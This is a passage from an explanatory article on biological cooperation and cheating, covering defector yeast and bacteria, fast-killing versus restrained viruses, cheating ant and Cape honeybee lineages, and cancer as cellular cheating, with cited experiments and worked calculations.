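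A harsher environment moves the line between survival and collapse. At 1,739-fold dilution a population must double almost eleven times a day, so it needs more cells or a larger share of cooperators to survive. A sudden rise to that level puts the old stable mixture on the collapse side of the line. At 1,333-fold the old mixture is still on the survival side, and in ten days there the population has time to settle into a new balance that can withstand the next rise. Mixed populations also survived when Sanchez and Gore raised the dilution gradually. They needed no new mutations, only time for the proportions of the two strains to change.

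Pure populations could withstand the change at either speed. Defectors therefore made survival depend on how fast conditions worsened as well as how bad they became.

### Why keeping 1% of the sugar matters

A small calculation shows how such a modest private share can protect cooperators. Let g(s) be a cell's growth rate when the surrounding liquid contains an amount s of simple sugar. A defector grows at g(s). A cooperator captures a little extra sugar, e, from its own production and pays a cost c for the enzyme. Its lead over the defector is

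g(s + e) − g(s) − c

Extra sugar greatly speeds the growth of a starving cell but barely helps one already growing near its limit. So the cooperator's lead can be positive when s is small and negative when s is large. For example, if g(s) = s/(1 + s), e = 0.05 and c = 0.02, the cooperator leads by about 0.028 when there is no sugar in the surroundings. The two grow equally fast at s = 0.56, and the cooperator trails by 0.018 at s = 4.

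A dense population releases a lot of sugar, which favours defectors. As defectors spread, the supply of sugar shrinks until cooperators have the advantage again. The defectors then stop spreading and a minority of cooperators survives, provided that the population has not already become too sparse to recover.

In the model of the gelatin-eating bacteria, e is zero. Cooperators draw on the same pool of digested food as everyone else, so they can never have an advantage. When they become sparse and stop making the enzyme, their disadvantage only shrinks towards zero. Their share then stays low, whereas the share of yeast cooperators rises.

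Game theorists call the two situations a prisoner's dilemma and a snowdrift game. In a prisoner's dilemma, an individual does better by defecting whatever the others do, and cooperation disappears unless something else supports it. In a snowdrift game, an individual does better by cooperating when few others do, because it gets some of the benefit of its own work. Allen and Nowak classify the yeast's situation as a snowdrift game.

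The private share is a well-supported explanation for why the yeast survived, but comparing the two experiments cannot isolate its effect, because they also differed in species, food and how the researchers removed cells. A better test would vary only how much sugar yeast cooperators keep.

Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, came closer to this by letting yeast evolve. They started six cultures in sucrose, each with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. After one day, cooperators had fallen to about 30%. They then diluted the cultures 100-fold every day for about 200 generations, and cooperators made up about 70% of each culture by the end.

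The evolved cooperators grew no faster in sucrose alone than their ancestors. But when they competed with the original defectors for a day, they made up about half the population instead of 30%. In every culture, cooperators had gained extra copies of stretches of DNA that contain genes for sugar transporters, which carry glucose and fructose into the cell. Raj and Saini think the extra copies let cooperators capture more of the sugar before it drifts away. Their mathematical model supports this idea, because cooperators that keep more sugar make up a larger share of the final mixture. In the example above, if e doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, defectors would take the lead at a sugar level of about 1.19 instead of 0.56.

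Cooperators would then have lasted by sharing less of what they made, but Raj and Saini inferred this from the genes and did not measure how much sugar the cells kept. Half of the cultures also had extra copies of the invertase gene, and some had changes that may help cells digest sucrose internally. The improvement did not depend on the presence of defectors, since cooperators that evolved alone in sucrose for 200 generations did about as well against the original defectors. The changes may have been a response to scarce sugar that also happened to protect cooperators from exploitation.

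### Crowding helps defectors in another yeast

Density can also matter when the shared benefit is not food. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) studied a yeast whose cooperators stick together in clusters. The clusters grow more slowly than single cells but sink four to five times as fast. Every day the researchers let each culture stand for seven minutes and transferred only liquid from the bottom of the tube, so a lineage had to sink quickly to survive. The defectors were single cells that did not form clusters themselves but could attach to the cooperators' clusters and sink with them.

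Zorrilla González and Travisano let the cells settle at full density or at three quarters, half or a quarter of it. They diluted the cultures after the day's growth had finished, so that density would affect how often cells met but not how fast they grew. Over 15 transfers, or about 60 generations, the defectors declined at every density, and faster in thinner cultures. Cooperators did about equally well at all four densities.

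The cause is probably that a defector in a sparse culture is less likely to meet a cluster before the settling period ends. In a separate test of a single settling period, defectors reached the bottom more successfully when the culture was dense, while density made little difference to the cooperators. Evolution during the experiment is an unlikely explanation, because defectors taken from a full-density culture on the last day competed much as the original ones did.

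Crowding therefore favours defectors in both yeasts, by making sugar plentiful in one and contact frequent in the other. But the two strains of *K. lactis* had not reached a stable balance when the experiment ended. Zorrilla González and Travisano estimated where the proportions would settle by extending curves fitted to the 15 days of data, and the estimates were lower for less dense cultures. They treat these estimates as summaries of a short-term trend, not firm predictions.

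These defectors also were not cancerous agents in this experiment. They divided faster than cooperators, but sinking poorly hurt them more than dividing faster helped. Both strains can grow alone in the broth, so the defectors were not destroying either strain's food supply, and the experiment did not test whether they could make a population collapse.

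## Viruses that use up their hosts: fast and restrained exploiters

Unlike the defecting bacteria and yeast, which gained by leaving others to make an enzyme, a virus can gain at its neighbours' expense simply by using up hosts faster than they do. In experiments with T4, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, fast strains displaced slower ones when the two shared hosts, although the slower strains produced more viruses when they had hosts to themselves. Which kind came to dominate depended on how far the viruses could travel.

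### Fast growth and efficient growth

Growth rate is how quickly an organism multiplies, and yield is how many offspring it makes from a given amount of food. Faster growth can lower yield. A type that grows fast but wastefully is a defector, because it eats food that its neighbours would have turned into more offspring.

Suppose a sealed pool holds 1,020 units of food. A fast cell divides every hour and uses 4 units for each new cell. A thrifty cell divides every two hours and uses 1 unit. A fast cell alone in the pool uses up the food in 8 hours and leaves 256 cells. A thrifty cell alone takes about 20 hours but leaves 1,021.

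Now put one of each in the same pool. When there are T thrifty cells there are T² fast ones, because the fast cells double twice as often. The food runs out when

4(T² − 1) + (T − 1) = 1,020

which gives T = 15.9. The pool ends up with about 252 fast cells and 16 thrifty ones. The thrifty cells still use food four times as efficiently, but most of it has gone before they can use it.

With many pools, the result depends on how many cells start each one. Suppose that when the food is gone, the cells from all the pools are mixed and each pool is restocked with a few drawn at random. If one cell starts each pool, the thrifty type's share always grows, because its pools leave four times as many cells as the fast type's. If two cells start each pool and half of all cells are thrifty, a quarter of the pools get two thrifty cells and leave 1,022 cells each. Those pools raise the thrifty type's overall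 share to 58%, even though its share falls sharply in every mixed pool. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The advantage disappears quickly as the number of founders rises:

| Cells starting each pool | Share of thrifty cells needed for them to spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 2 | More than 30% |
| 3 | More than 73% |
| 4 | More than 97% |
| 5 or more | They decline at any share |

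Bachmann and colleagues ran a laboratory version of this, which Wortel, Noor and colleagues (2018) describe in *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*. They grew bacteria in separate droplets of food suspended in oil. When the food ran out, they mixed the cells and distributed them among new droplets. The bacteria evolved higher yields and slower growth.

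### Rapacious and prudent T4

A T4 virus attaches to a bacterium, injects its genes and uses the cell to make copies of itself. The cell then bursts and releases them. In the model from *Competitive advantages of T-even phage lysis inhibition in response to secondary infection* (Hvid and Mitarai, 2024), this takes at least 20 minutes and releases up to 150 viruses. A virus that bursts its host sooner can infect the next one sooner, but usually releases fewer copies. Killing quickly also reduces the future supply of hosts, since bacteria the virus has not yet reached would otherwise keep dividing.

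Biologists tested how migration affects this trade-off by keeping T4 and *E. coli* in large networks of small populations. Migrants could move only locally in some networks and between any two populations in others. When the evolved viruses competed for shared hosts, "rapacious" ones displaced "prudent" ones, but the prudent ones were more productive alone. Prudent viruses dominated under local migration, and rapacious ones evolved under unrestricted migration.

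Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, found that mutations in a single gene, *rI*, made the virus more virulent and were enough to explain why better competitors were less productive. The mutants were more common under unrestricted migration. Under local migration, the viruses were less infectious and harmed their hosts less. The more virulent viruses entered and left cells quickly and produced less because they wiped out the local bacteria so fast. This loss of productivity is a component tragedy, in the terms used for other commons.

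Mutations in *rI* disrupt a behaviour called lysis inhibition. When a second virus attaches to a cell that normal T4 has already infected, the cell delays bursting and eventually releases many more copies. The second attachment is a sign that viruses have begun to outnumber hosts, so there is less to gain from bursting early. Normal T4 can therefore burst cells quickly while hosts are plentiful and delay when hosts run short.

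Fast strains may not always win a shared pool. Hvid and Mitarai simulated normal T4 and a fast-bursting mutant in one well-mixed culture for 20 hours. Normal T4 won under most settings, often even when delaying the burst did not increase the number of copies per cell. Cells infected with normal T4 stayed intact and kept absorbing free viruses, including mutants. The absorbed mutants were wasted because a cell produces only the strain that infected it first. In one run, the number of free mutants fell by almost half after its peak.

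But the simulated culture had a single batch of bacteria and nowhere else for viruses to go. In a network, fast viruses can move on to new hosts before slower ones have used up the old ones. Slow bursting also helps less in a model of a chemostat, where the bacteria keep growing. *Host physiology-dependent lysis timing shapes bacteriophage competition under nutrient fluctuations* reports only a limited advantage there for a virus that delays bursting when its hosts grow slowly.

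### Why a rapacious lineage can die with its patch

Suppose a rapacious mutant appears in a patch of prudent viruses. It infects more of the remaining bacteria than they do, and its descendants soon make up most of the local viruses. The bacteria then die out, and the mutant lineage ends unless some of its viruses reach living bacteria elsewhere. A prudent lineage keeps its hosts for longer, so it sends out more migrants over a longer time.

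What counts is how many new patches a lineage starts before its own runs out of hosts:

new patches = successful colonisations per day × days the patch lasts

If a patch of prudent viruses lasts 10 days, a patch of rapacious ones lasts 2, and each starts 0.3 new patches a day, then a prudent patch starts 3 new patches in its lifetime and a rapacious patch starts 0.6. The rapacious lineage dwindles even though it displaces the prudent one in every patch they share. If easier travel raises the rate to 1 a day for both, each rapacious patch starts 2 new ones and the lineage spreads. A prudent patch would start 10 if left alone, but rapacious migrants now keep arriving and displacing the prudent viruses.

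Local migration especially lowers the rapacious lineage's rate, because when it empties a patch, its relatives have often already emptied the neighbouring ones. Without any migration, though, each local extinction is permanent, because neither bacteria nor viruses can recolonise patches where they have died out. Too much migration makes the populations in different patches rise and fall together, so they may all die out at once.

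Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, looked for the same mechanism in bacteria without any virus. They used three strains of *E. coli*, one that made a toxin, one that was sensitive to it, and one that was resistant. The toxin-maker killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker. A resistant mutant that grew faster would therefore harm itself in the long run. It would displace the toxin-makers that held back the sensitive strain, and the sensitive strain would then displace the mutant.

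The researchers grew the bacteria in 96-well plates, diluting them and moving some between wells every 12 hours. They then tested how well the evolved resistant cells competed against their ancestor. These cells competed least well when they had evolved with all three strains present and migration only between neighbouring wells. They competed significantly better when migrants could go to any well, or when the resistant strain had lived alone, where faster growth had no such harmful consequence.

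Nahum and colleagues tested whether restraint might have evolved only because local migration slows the spread of any useful mutation. In their simulation, resistant cells lived alone but had to copy the patches and migrations of resistant cells in a full community. The cells were just as divided, but a fast mutant no longer made its own patch more likely to die out. Growth rates stayed low for a while, then rose to the level found in simulations that shuffled the resistant patches. So division alone delayed the evolution of fast growth, but for restraint to last, fast growers also had to make their own patches more likely to die out.

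### When speed is not wasteful

The viruses and the imaginary cells both gained speed by giving up yield, but many organisms can be both fast and efficient. Wortel and colleagues calculated the growth rate and yield of hundreds of ways *E. coli* could turn sugar into new cells. A cell that extracts more energy from its sugar often has less energy left to drive the chemical reactions forward, so it may need more enzymes to keep them going at the same speed, which leaves less protein for growth. But an efficient cell also has to process less sugar, which saves enzymes, so higher efficiency can either slow growth or speed it up.

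With plenty of oxygen and sugar, the conflict was slight:

| Way of growing, with plenty of oxygen | Yield (grams per mole of carbon) | Growth rate (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest yield | 22.1 | 0.422 |
| A compromise | 20.8 | 0.699 |
| Fastest growth | 18.6 | 0.739 |

The compromise reached about 94% of the best yield and 95% of the best growth rate, so a wasteful mutant would have little to gain. But when oxygen was scarce, wasteful pathways allowed growth two to three times as fast as efficient ones. These are calculations of what the cell's chemistry allows, and real bacteria may not use the best options.

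When food is scarce, growth speed and efficiency can even rise together. Lipson (2015), in *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield*, explains that a cell must use some food just to stay alive. A cell that takes ten hours to divide needs ten hours of upkeep per division, while one that takes an hour needs only one, so slow growth is less efficient under these conditions. Lipson expects a trade-off between speed and efficiency mainly where food is moderately or very plentiful, and the opposite pattern where cells are close to starving or under severe stress.

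A virus can also be restrained by attaching to cells less efficiently. *Social Bacteriophages*, a review of how viruses of bacteria affect one another, describes a virus called ID11 that evolved this trait in a spatially divided setting. It took no longer to burst cells and released as many copies, but the bacteria had more time to multiply before infection, so the virus spread further.

Divided populations can favour fast killers too. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) studied a virus of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some strains killed in about 29 minutes and others in about 37. The fast killers competed better inside cells infected by several viruses but spread less well to new hosts. The researchers put the viruses in sets of 12 wells, each with 100 bacteria and 100 million viruses, and mixed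 the wells of each set at every transfer. They transferred some sets every 8 hours and others every 24, by which time hosts had become scarcer.

After three transfers, viruses in the 24-hour sets killed in about 28 minutes, whether each well had started with one strain or two. In the 8-hour sets, viruses in wells that had started with a single strain killed more slowly, in about 31 minutes. Leggett and colleagues interpret the fast killers' success under scarcity as another form of prudence, because these viruses spread less readily. None of the starting strains both killed slowly and spread poorly, so the experiment could not show whether such a strain would have done as well. The result also comes from an extreme case, with a million viruses for every bacterium at the start.

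So subdivision does not favour slowness as such. It favours whatever makes a patch more productive, and speed sometimes does.

### Collapse that helps cooperators recover

Subdivision can also protect producers of a public good, and defectors may bring about their own decline. When the few survivors of a collapse spread out, some of the groups they form happen to contain only cooperators. If one cell in five is a cooperator, a group founded by two cells has a 4% chance of containing only cooperators, while a group founded by ten has a chance of about one in ten million.

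*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) simulates a population whose members meet in random groups. Each member gains r times the fraction of cooperators in its group, and cooperators also lose 1. If r is 3 and a large group has 20% cooperators, a defector gains 0.6 and a cooperator has a net loss of 0.4. In a group of only cooperators, each would have a net gain of 2. As defectors spread, the population shrinks until groups contain only a few members. Groups of only cooperators then grow and restore the population, after which defectors invade again.

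To test the main steps, the researchers engineered two strains of *E. coli*. Cooperators released a molecule that helps cells survive the antibiotic gentamicin. Defectors could use the molecule but did not make it. Populations that were 20% cooperators grew in small wells, where the molecule built up before the researchers added gentamicin. At first there were so many cells that every well had nearly the same mixture. The populations shrank, especially at the higher of two doses, but the share of cooperators barely changed, so the collapse itself did not favour them.

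The benefit came in the next round, when Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues started new wells at the densities and mixtures left by the collapse. After the more severe collapse, each occupied well began with very few cells, and many contained only one type. Wells with only cooperators were far more likely to recover from another dose than wells with only defectors. Across all the wells combined, the cooperators' share typically rose and the population recovered.

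The researchers followed some complete sets of wells to the end, but most of the evidence comes from separate tests of pure cooperator and pure defector groups. The experiment showed one collapse and one recovery, and the repeated cycle appeared only in the simulation. Defectors could also survive without the public good if they mutated to resist the antibiotic. This happened more often in large populations and at lower doses, so it was less of a problem after a severe collapse.

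A collapse can also help cooperators by leaving empty patches. In *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015) simulated 144 patches of microbes, each starting with 100,000 individuals, half of them defectors. In most runs everything died after about 200 hours. Occasionally, the last defectors in a patch died by chance before the last cooperators, and the surviving cooperators multiplied. Their migrants could settle empty patches nearby, where migrating defectors starved. This rescued cooperation when migration was neither too rare nor too frequent.

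Such a rescue is possible only if very small groups of cooperators can grow. In the main version of this simulation, a single cooperator in an empty patch founded a lasting population 41% of the time. The yeast that depend on invertase would have more trouble, because even a population made up only of cooperators needs a minimum density to recover.

### Shelter on the wall of a vessel

Cooperators may not need to wait for a collapse if they can keep some of the benefit near themselves. Defectors drove gelatin-eating bacteria to collapse in a chemostat, and in the model of that stirred liquid, cooperators had no way to do this. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel, 2025) models a similar vessel in which cooperators can also stick to the wall and form a biofilm, a layer of cells held together by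 material they secrete. The biofilm retains some of the enzyme its cells make, so cooperators there get more of the digested food. Cells that break off the wall replenish the cooperators in the liquid.

Lynn and colleagues chose simulation settings at random, kept those under which cooperators could survive both on the wall and in the liquid, and added defectors. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in 74.2% of the simulations, and the defectors died out in 13.1%. Both collapsed in only 56 simulations (0.056%). Most of the rest had mixed outcomes, such as a stable biofilm in a vessel whose liquid had lost its bacteria. When there was no biofilm, adding defectors caused collapse.

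The collapses occurred when the biofilm could not grow large enough because cells stuck to the wall too slowly, broke off too fast, or grew too slowly to replace those lost. Starting with few cooperators and many defectors also made collapse more likely.

The 0.056% figure depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often real biofilms fail. The model also confines defectors to the liquid, so it does not show how much protection would remain if they could settle in the biofilm and share the food there.

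### When subdivision fails

*Social Bacteriophages* describes two opposing kinds of selection. Rapacious viruses outcompete prudent ones within each patch, but patches of prudent viruses outlast or outproduce the others. If viruses often mix between patches, the rapacious ones win, because they can leave a patch before they have destroyed their supply of hosts.

Patches can also stay separate for too long. Mutation can produce a defector inside a patch of pure cooperators, and with enough time its descendants will take over. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene*, a paper on viruses engineered to carry an added gene, points out that the population must disperse and form new patches before mutant defectors can invade the old ones. The best time to disperse therefore depends on how fast defectors spread within a patch and how quickly an exhausted patch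 dies.

Large founding groups hurt cooperators even when the timing is right, because they make every patch resemble the whole population and leave few patches of pure cooperators to outgrow the rest. In the example of fast and thrifty cells, five founders per pool were enough to make the thrifty type decline from any starting share. Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues also saw little variation among wells in their first round, when about 10,000 cells started each well.

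Finally, a defector can survive ruining its patch if it reaches new ones quickly enough. A lineage that exhausts its patch in two days can persist if it spreads to at least one new patch in that time. Some cheating lineages of ants and honeybees survive by spreading from one colony to another.

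## Ants and honeybees: cheating lineages inside insect colonies

One lineage of ants in Japan has lasted for at least 200 generations even though it harms the colonies it lives in. A lineage of honeybees in South Africa does more damage, usually killing the colonies it takes over. Both consist of females that reproduce without mating, so a daughter inherits nearly all her mother's genes, including those that make her a defector. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, discuss both under the heading of "social cancer". Among whole animals, these lineages are the closest match to a cancerous agent.

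### Ants that lay eggs and leave the work to others

The ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Every member of a colony is a female that can lay eggs without mating. Ordinary ants lay eggs while they are young and take over the colony's work as they age. Some colonies also contain larger ants, with more egg-producing tubes in their ovaries, that do little except lay eggs. In the field, ordinary ants have less reproductive success in colonies with a larger share of these ants.

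A large egg-layer exploits the workers only if her genes differ from theirs. If she had the same genes, she would in effect be a queen, and their labour would spread their own genes through her. Genetic tests in one population found a lineage made up entirely of large ants, living in several colonies among nestmates with different genes. Ordinary lineages also seem able to produce large ants, probably when food is plentiful, so size alone does not identify a defector.

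In 2013, Shigeto Dobata and Kazuki Tsuji tested what happens when defector ants and workers live together. According to Ryukyu Shimpo's *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013), defectors outlived the workers in their groups and had more offspring, which did not work either. Workers that left the nest to do their tasks died sooner, apparently from overwork, because they also had to do the defectors' work. Groups made up only of defectors could not produce offspring.

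These ants are therefore cancerous agents, and a colony they took over entirely would eventually die out. But the experiment only measured what happens inside a group, and what happens to a whole population also depends on how defectors move between colonies.

### How the lineage outlives its colonies

A cheating lineage confined to a single colony should not last long. If defectors left twice as many offspring as workers did, they would go from 1% of the colony to a majority in seven generations.

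Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2011) compared genes in *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'* and estimated that the defectors in one field population belong to a single lineage that has survived for 200 to 9,200 generations. Even 200 generations is far longer than the lineage could be expected to last in one colony. It has survived by spreading to new colonies before the old ones fail, much as fast-killing viruses and a few transmissible tumours spread between animals.

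Too much movement could be dangerous, because the defectors might then reach every colony. Dobata and colleagues found that ants living further apart were less alike genetically, which suggests that few of them travel far. They think this limited movement has probably saved the population from total collapse, but they did not compare populations with more and less movement. Still, workers and defectors appear to have coexisted in the same population for at least 25 years.

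It is less clear how a defector gets into a new colony. Ants usually tell nestmates from strangers by the mixture of waxy chemicals, called hydrocarbons, on their bodies, and *P. punctatus* colonies are hostile to strangers. Some parasitic ants of other species lack the chemicals that would identify them as strangers. A defector might also enter through a merger. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* reports that unrelated ants of this species cooperate and that their colonies can fuse. A defector in one of two merging colonies would gain new hosts without having to avoid detection.

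More recent work suggests that recognition does keep some defectors out. In a conference poster, *Discrimination against non-nestmates functions to exclude socially parasitic conspecifics*, Nakamura and Dobata (2025) concluded that *P. punctatus* colonies exclude parasitic members of their own species by discriminating against outsiders. The poster's listing gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

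Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013) studied another ant that reproduces without mating, *Cerapachys biroi*, in *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant Cerapachys biroi*. Colonies on Okinawa discriminated against foreign workers, especially those from unrelated lineages. No colony contained more than one lineage, and relatedness within colonies averaged 0.99, where 1 means genetically identical. A foreign cheating lineage has little chance of establishing itself in colonies like these, although a new mutation could still produce a defector from within.

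If a cheating lineage persists for long enough, it may become a separate species. Biologists think that some parasitic ants began this way. Live Science's *Every ant is a queen in this parasitic species* describes a parasitic ant, *Temnothorax kinomurai*, that has no workers and has been found at only nine places in Japan. The species consists of queens that clone themselves and take over the colonies of another species. Whatever its origin, it can do without its own workers only because the host species supplies them.

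### When moving defectors keep nests alive

Limited movement is one possible explanation for why the ants survive. Another is that defectors move fast, which can prevent nests from collapsing in a model by Young and Belmonte (2017), *Fast cheater migration stabilizes coexistence in a public goods dilemma on networks*.

In the model, workers produce a public good. Let x be the workers' share of a nest and N its total population. With the standard settings, and ignoring a small correction that matters only in nearly empty nests, the growth rates per ant are

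workers: 5x − 3 − N

defectors: 6x − 3.7 − N

The first term in each is the benefit from the public good, and N represents crowding. The 3 is the workers' death rate (2) plus the burden of working (1). Defectors don't bear that burden, but their death rate is 3.7.

A nest of workers alone settles at a population of 2. In a mixed nest, the defectors' growth rate minus the workers' is x − 0.7, where x is the workers' fraction of the nest. The defectors' share therefore grows when workers make up more than 70% of the nest and shrinks when they make up less. The mixed nest survives, but it settles at 70% workers and a total population of 0.5, a quarter of the size workers reach alone.

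Young and Belmonte then let ants move towards nests where they would do better. Suppose two nests each have a population of 0.5, with 75% workers in nest A and 65% in nest B. Both kinds of ant do better in A. If 0.03 units of workers move there, the workers' share rises to 76% in A and falls to 63% in B. If the share in B falls below 60%, B shrinks however much room it has. But if 0.03 units of defectors move instead, the workers' shares become almost equal, at 71% in A and 69% in B.

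When workers move much faster than defectors, they can leave a struggling nest and its defectors behind. As the workers' relative speed increases in the model, the populations first rise and fall in cycles, then fluctuate in a more complicated way. Finally, one or more nests collapse. Fast-moving defectors prevent this by following the workers and spreading the damage.

The calculation above begins with defectors in both nests, while Dobata and colleagues were concerned with defectors reaching colonies that had none. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that limited movement saved the real ants. The model also has no nestmate recognition to keep strangers out.

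Young and Belmonte argue that their results broadly agree with what happens in both the ant and the honeybee, but one assumption fits the ant poorly. The stable mixture requires a defector death rate above 3, the sum of the workers' death rate and burden, whereas in the 2013 experiment defectors outlived workers. The model therefore describes one way nests can survive, but the ants may survive for another reason.

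### How honeybees stop workers from breeding

A honeybee colony normally has one queen, who mates and lays nearly all the eggs. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which in most subspecies become males, called drones. Few of these eggs become adults. According to Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, only about 0.1% of the drones in a normal colony come from workers' eggs.

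Two main barriers limit reproduction by workers. The queen releases scents, or pheromones, that keep most workers' ovaries inactive. If a worker lays anyway, other workers may recognise her eggs and eat them, or attack her because her own scent has changed. Biologists call this worker policing. An experiment on the ant *Aphaenogaster cockerelli* showed that scent can trigger these attacks. When researchers put a synthetic chemical typical of fertile ants on workers that were not breeding, nestmates attacked them in colonies with a queen, but not in queenless colonies where workers had already begun to reproduce.

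Policing can spread because of how bees are related. A drone has no father, so all his genes come from his mother. If you pick one of a queen's son's genes at random, there is a 50% chance that a given worker has inherited the same copy. For another worker's son, the chance depends on k, the number of males that mated with the queen, assuming each fathered an equal share of the workers:

chance = 25% + 50%/k

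The 25% covers genes that came from the queen. The son's other genes came from the other worker's father, and the two workers share those only if they have the same father. With one father the chance is 75%, so a worker would pass on more of her genes by sparing her sister's son than by making room for the queen's. With two fathers, the chance is the same for a worker's son as for a queen's son. With ten, the chance for a worker's son is only 30%, and workers pass on more of their genes by replacing him with a son of the queen. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so their workers benefit from policing.

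Hosts have even more reason to act against an invader from an unrelated colony, because her offspring are not related to any of them. But they have difficulty recognising her in time.

### The descendants of one Cape worker

The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, lives in the far south of South Africa. More than 99% of the unfertilised eggs its workers lay develop into females, compared with less than 1% in other subspecies. Cape workers' ovaries have 10 to 20 egg-producing tubes instead of 1 to 5. Parasitic Cape workers also produce queen pheromones and live for three to five months, compared with about six weeks for non-parasitic workers.

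These abilities do not destroy Cape colonies in their native range, where workers rarely breed while a queen is present and most reproduction is sexual. Even so, Wallberg and colleagues report that workers' offspring make up 40% to 60% of the young queens raised when colonies swarm.

In 1990, after beekeepers had taken Cape bees north, Cape bee workers began to invade colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, on a large scale. The invaders there all descend from a single worker and are genetically almost identical, so biologists call them a clone. By 2019 they had spread over about 275,000 square kilometres, and Neumann and Pirk put the losses at thousands of colonies a year (*Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, 2019).

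An invasion begins when a clone worker enters a host colony, often one that has lost its queen. Guards do little to stop her. Beekman and colleagues reported in 2002 that *scutellata* guards gave parasitic Cape workers no special treatment. Once inside, she starts to make queen-like pheromones. Host workers feed such dominant bees a protein-rich jelly, which helps their ovaries develop. A Cape worker takes 6.5 days on average to become reproductively active.

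If the host queen is still alive, she and the invaders compete through their pheromones. The clone has probably evolved to make its own signals quickly and to resist hers, and the contest usually ends with her death. Martin and colleagues found in 2002 that the invaders' eggs also escape the policing that normally destroys workers' eggs. The hosts then raise the young clones as their own.

Once the queen dies, the colony produces no new host workers. A worker takes about three weeks to develop and then lives for about six, so most of the hosts are gone about nine weeks after the queen lays her last egg. The clones can live longer, but they depend on the hosts' labour, so the colony dies. Some clones will have moved to other colonies by then.

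Within a colony, the clone that becomes a false queen fastest leaves the most daughters, even if this shortens the colony's life. Researchers have called this "short-sighted" evolution, and it resembles the evolution of viruses that use up their hosts too quickly.

Researchers have not settled how many genetic changes such a parasite needs. Wallberg and colleagues compared the genomes of 10 Cape bees with those of 20 bees from two other African subspecies. Most of the DNA was very similar, but a few regions differed sharply and showed signs of strong selection. Some genes in those regions may affect ovaries, hormones or how eggs form, so several genes could be involved. But Aumer and colleagues argued in 2019 that changing a single letter of DNA turns a worker into a parasite. If they are right, similar lineages could arise quite easily.

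### What holds the clone back

Some host queens survive an invasion. In *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens*, Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2018) collected 28 clone workers from infested colonies that still had a queen and 36 from infested colonies without one. Only 3 of the 28 had active ovaries, all at an early stage, while all 36 from the queenless colonies did. The main queen pheromone made up 8% of the mixture in the clones' scent glands when a queen was present and 66% when she was absent. The researchers had expected the clones to develop as false queens in both kinds of colony.

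Mumoki and colleagues conclude that host queens suppress the clones. Causation could also run partly the other way, because some colonies may have lost their queens after the clones had developed. The researchers collected bees of unknown ages from already infested colonies, so they could not tell which came first. Removing the queens from half of a group of newly infested colonies would help separate the two explanations.

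Host workers can also throw invaders out. Neumann and Pirk placed newly emerged bees in four small *scutellata* colonies, each with a queen and about 3,000 workers. Every colony received 50 clone workers, 50 ordinary Cape workers and 50 unrelated workers of its own subspecies. The researchers counted the survivors twice a day for ten days and removed any that remained. After 36 hours they repeated the test with new bees. The average share of introduced bees lost each day was:

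| Introduced bees | First exposure | Second exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Clone workers | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Ordinary Cape workers | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Workers of the hosts' subspecies | 13.8% | 21.3% |

If a colony lost a steady 19.7% of its clone workers a day, 12 of 50 would remain after 6.5 days, when they could start to breed. At 39.4%, only 2 would remain. The clones actually disappeared faster at first. More than 90% were gone within a day, and none stayed long enough to activate their ovaries. But even one missed clone can threaten the hosts, because if it escapes the queen's influence it can produce daughters without mating.

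The colonies may have learned to recognise the intruders' scent. The clones disappeared faster than ordinary Cape bees only on the second exposure, which fits that idea, since nearly identical bees may be easier to learn to recognise. But the experiment does not establish this, because all four colonies had both exposures at the same times and none skipped the first. Something else that changed between the two rounds could have made the hosts more aggressive. Bees from the hosts' own subspecies also disappeared faster the second time, which suggests that part of the change was general. Four colonies are a small sample, however many bees each received, and the experiment was done in 2004, so it is weak evidence of how well colonies resist the clone today.

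These defences work best in a healthy colony with a queen. Mumoki and colleagues suspect that disease, poor food, a weak queen or an unusual mix of young and old bees makes a takeover more likely. That would fit Ducasse and colleagues' wider argument that cheaters multiply where a disturbance has weakened enforcement and resources are plentiful. Cape workers from queenless colonies are also better at becoming false queens than those that have lived under a queen, so a colony that the clone has already ruined may send out the most dangerous invaders.

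## Cancer in the body: how cells are kept from multiplying freely

A cancer cell almost always dies with its body, which may contain trillions of cells, whereas a cheating ant or bee can outlive the colony it ruins by moving to another one. Most animals that reach adulthood can reproduce before a cancer kills them, because several overlapping safeguards control how their cells multiply.

### Five ways for a cell to cheat

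*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five forms of cooperation among the cells of a complex organism and treats cancer as a breakdown of this cooperation. The paper defines cheating as breaking a shared rule, including one encoded in the genes, in a way that benefits the cheater.

| Form of cooperation | What cells normally do | What cheating looks like |
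|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Most cells divide rarely or stop altogether | A cell and its descendants keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Damaged or unneeded cells destroy themselves | A cell survives when it should die |
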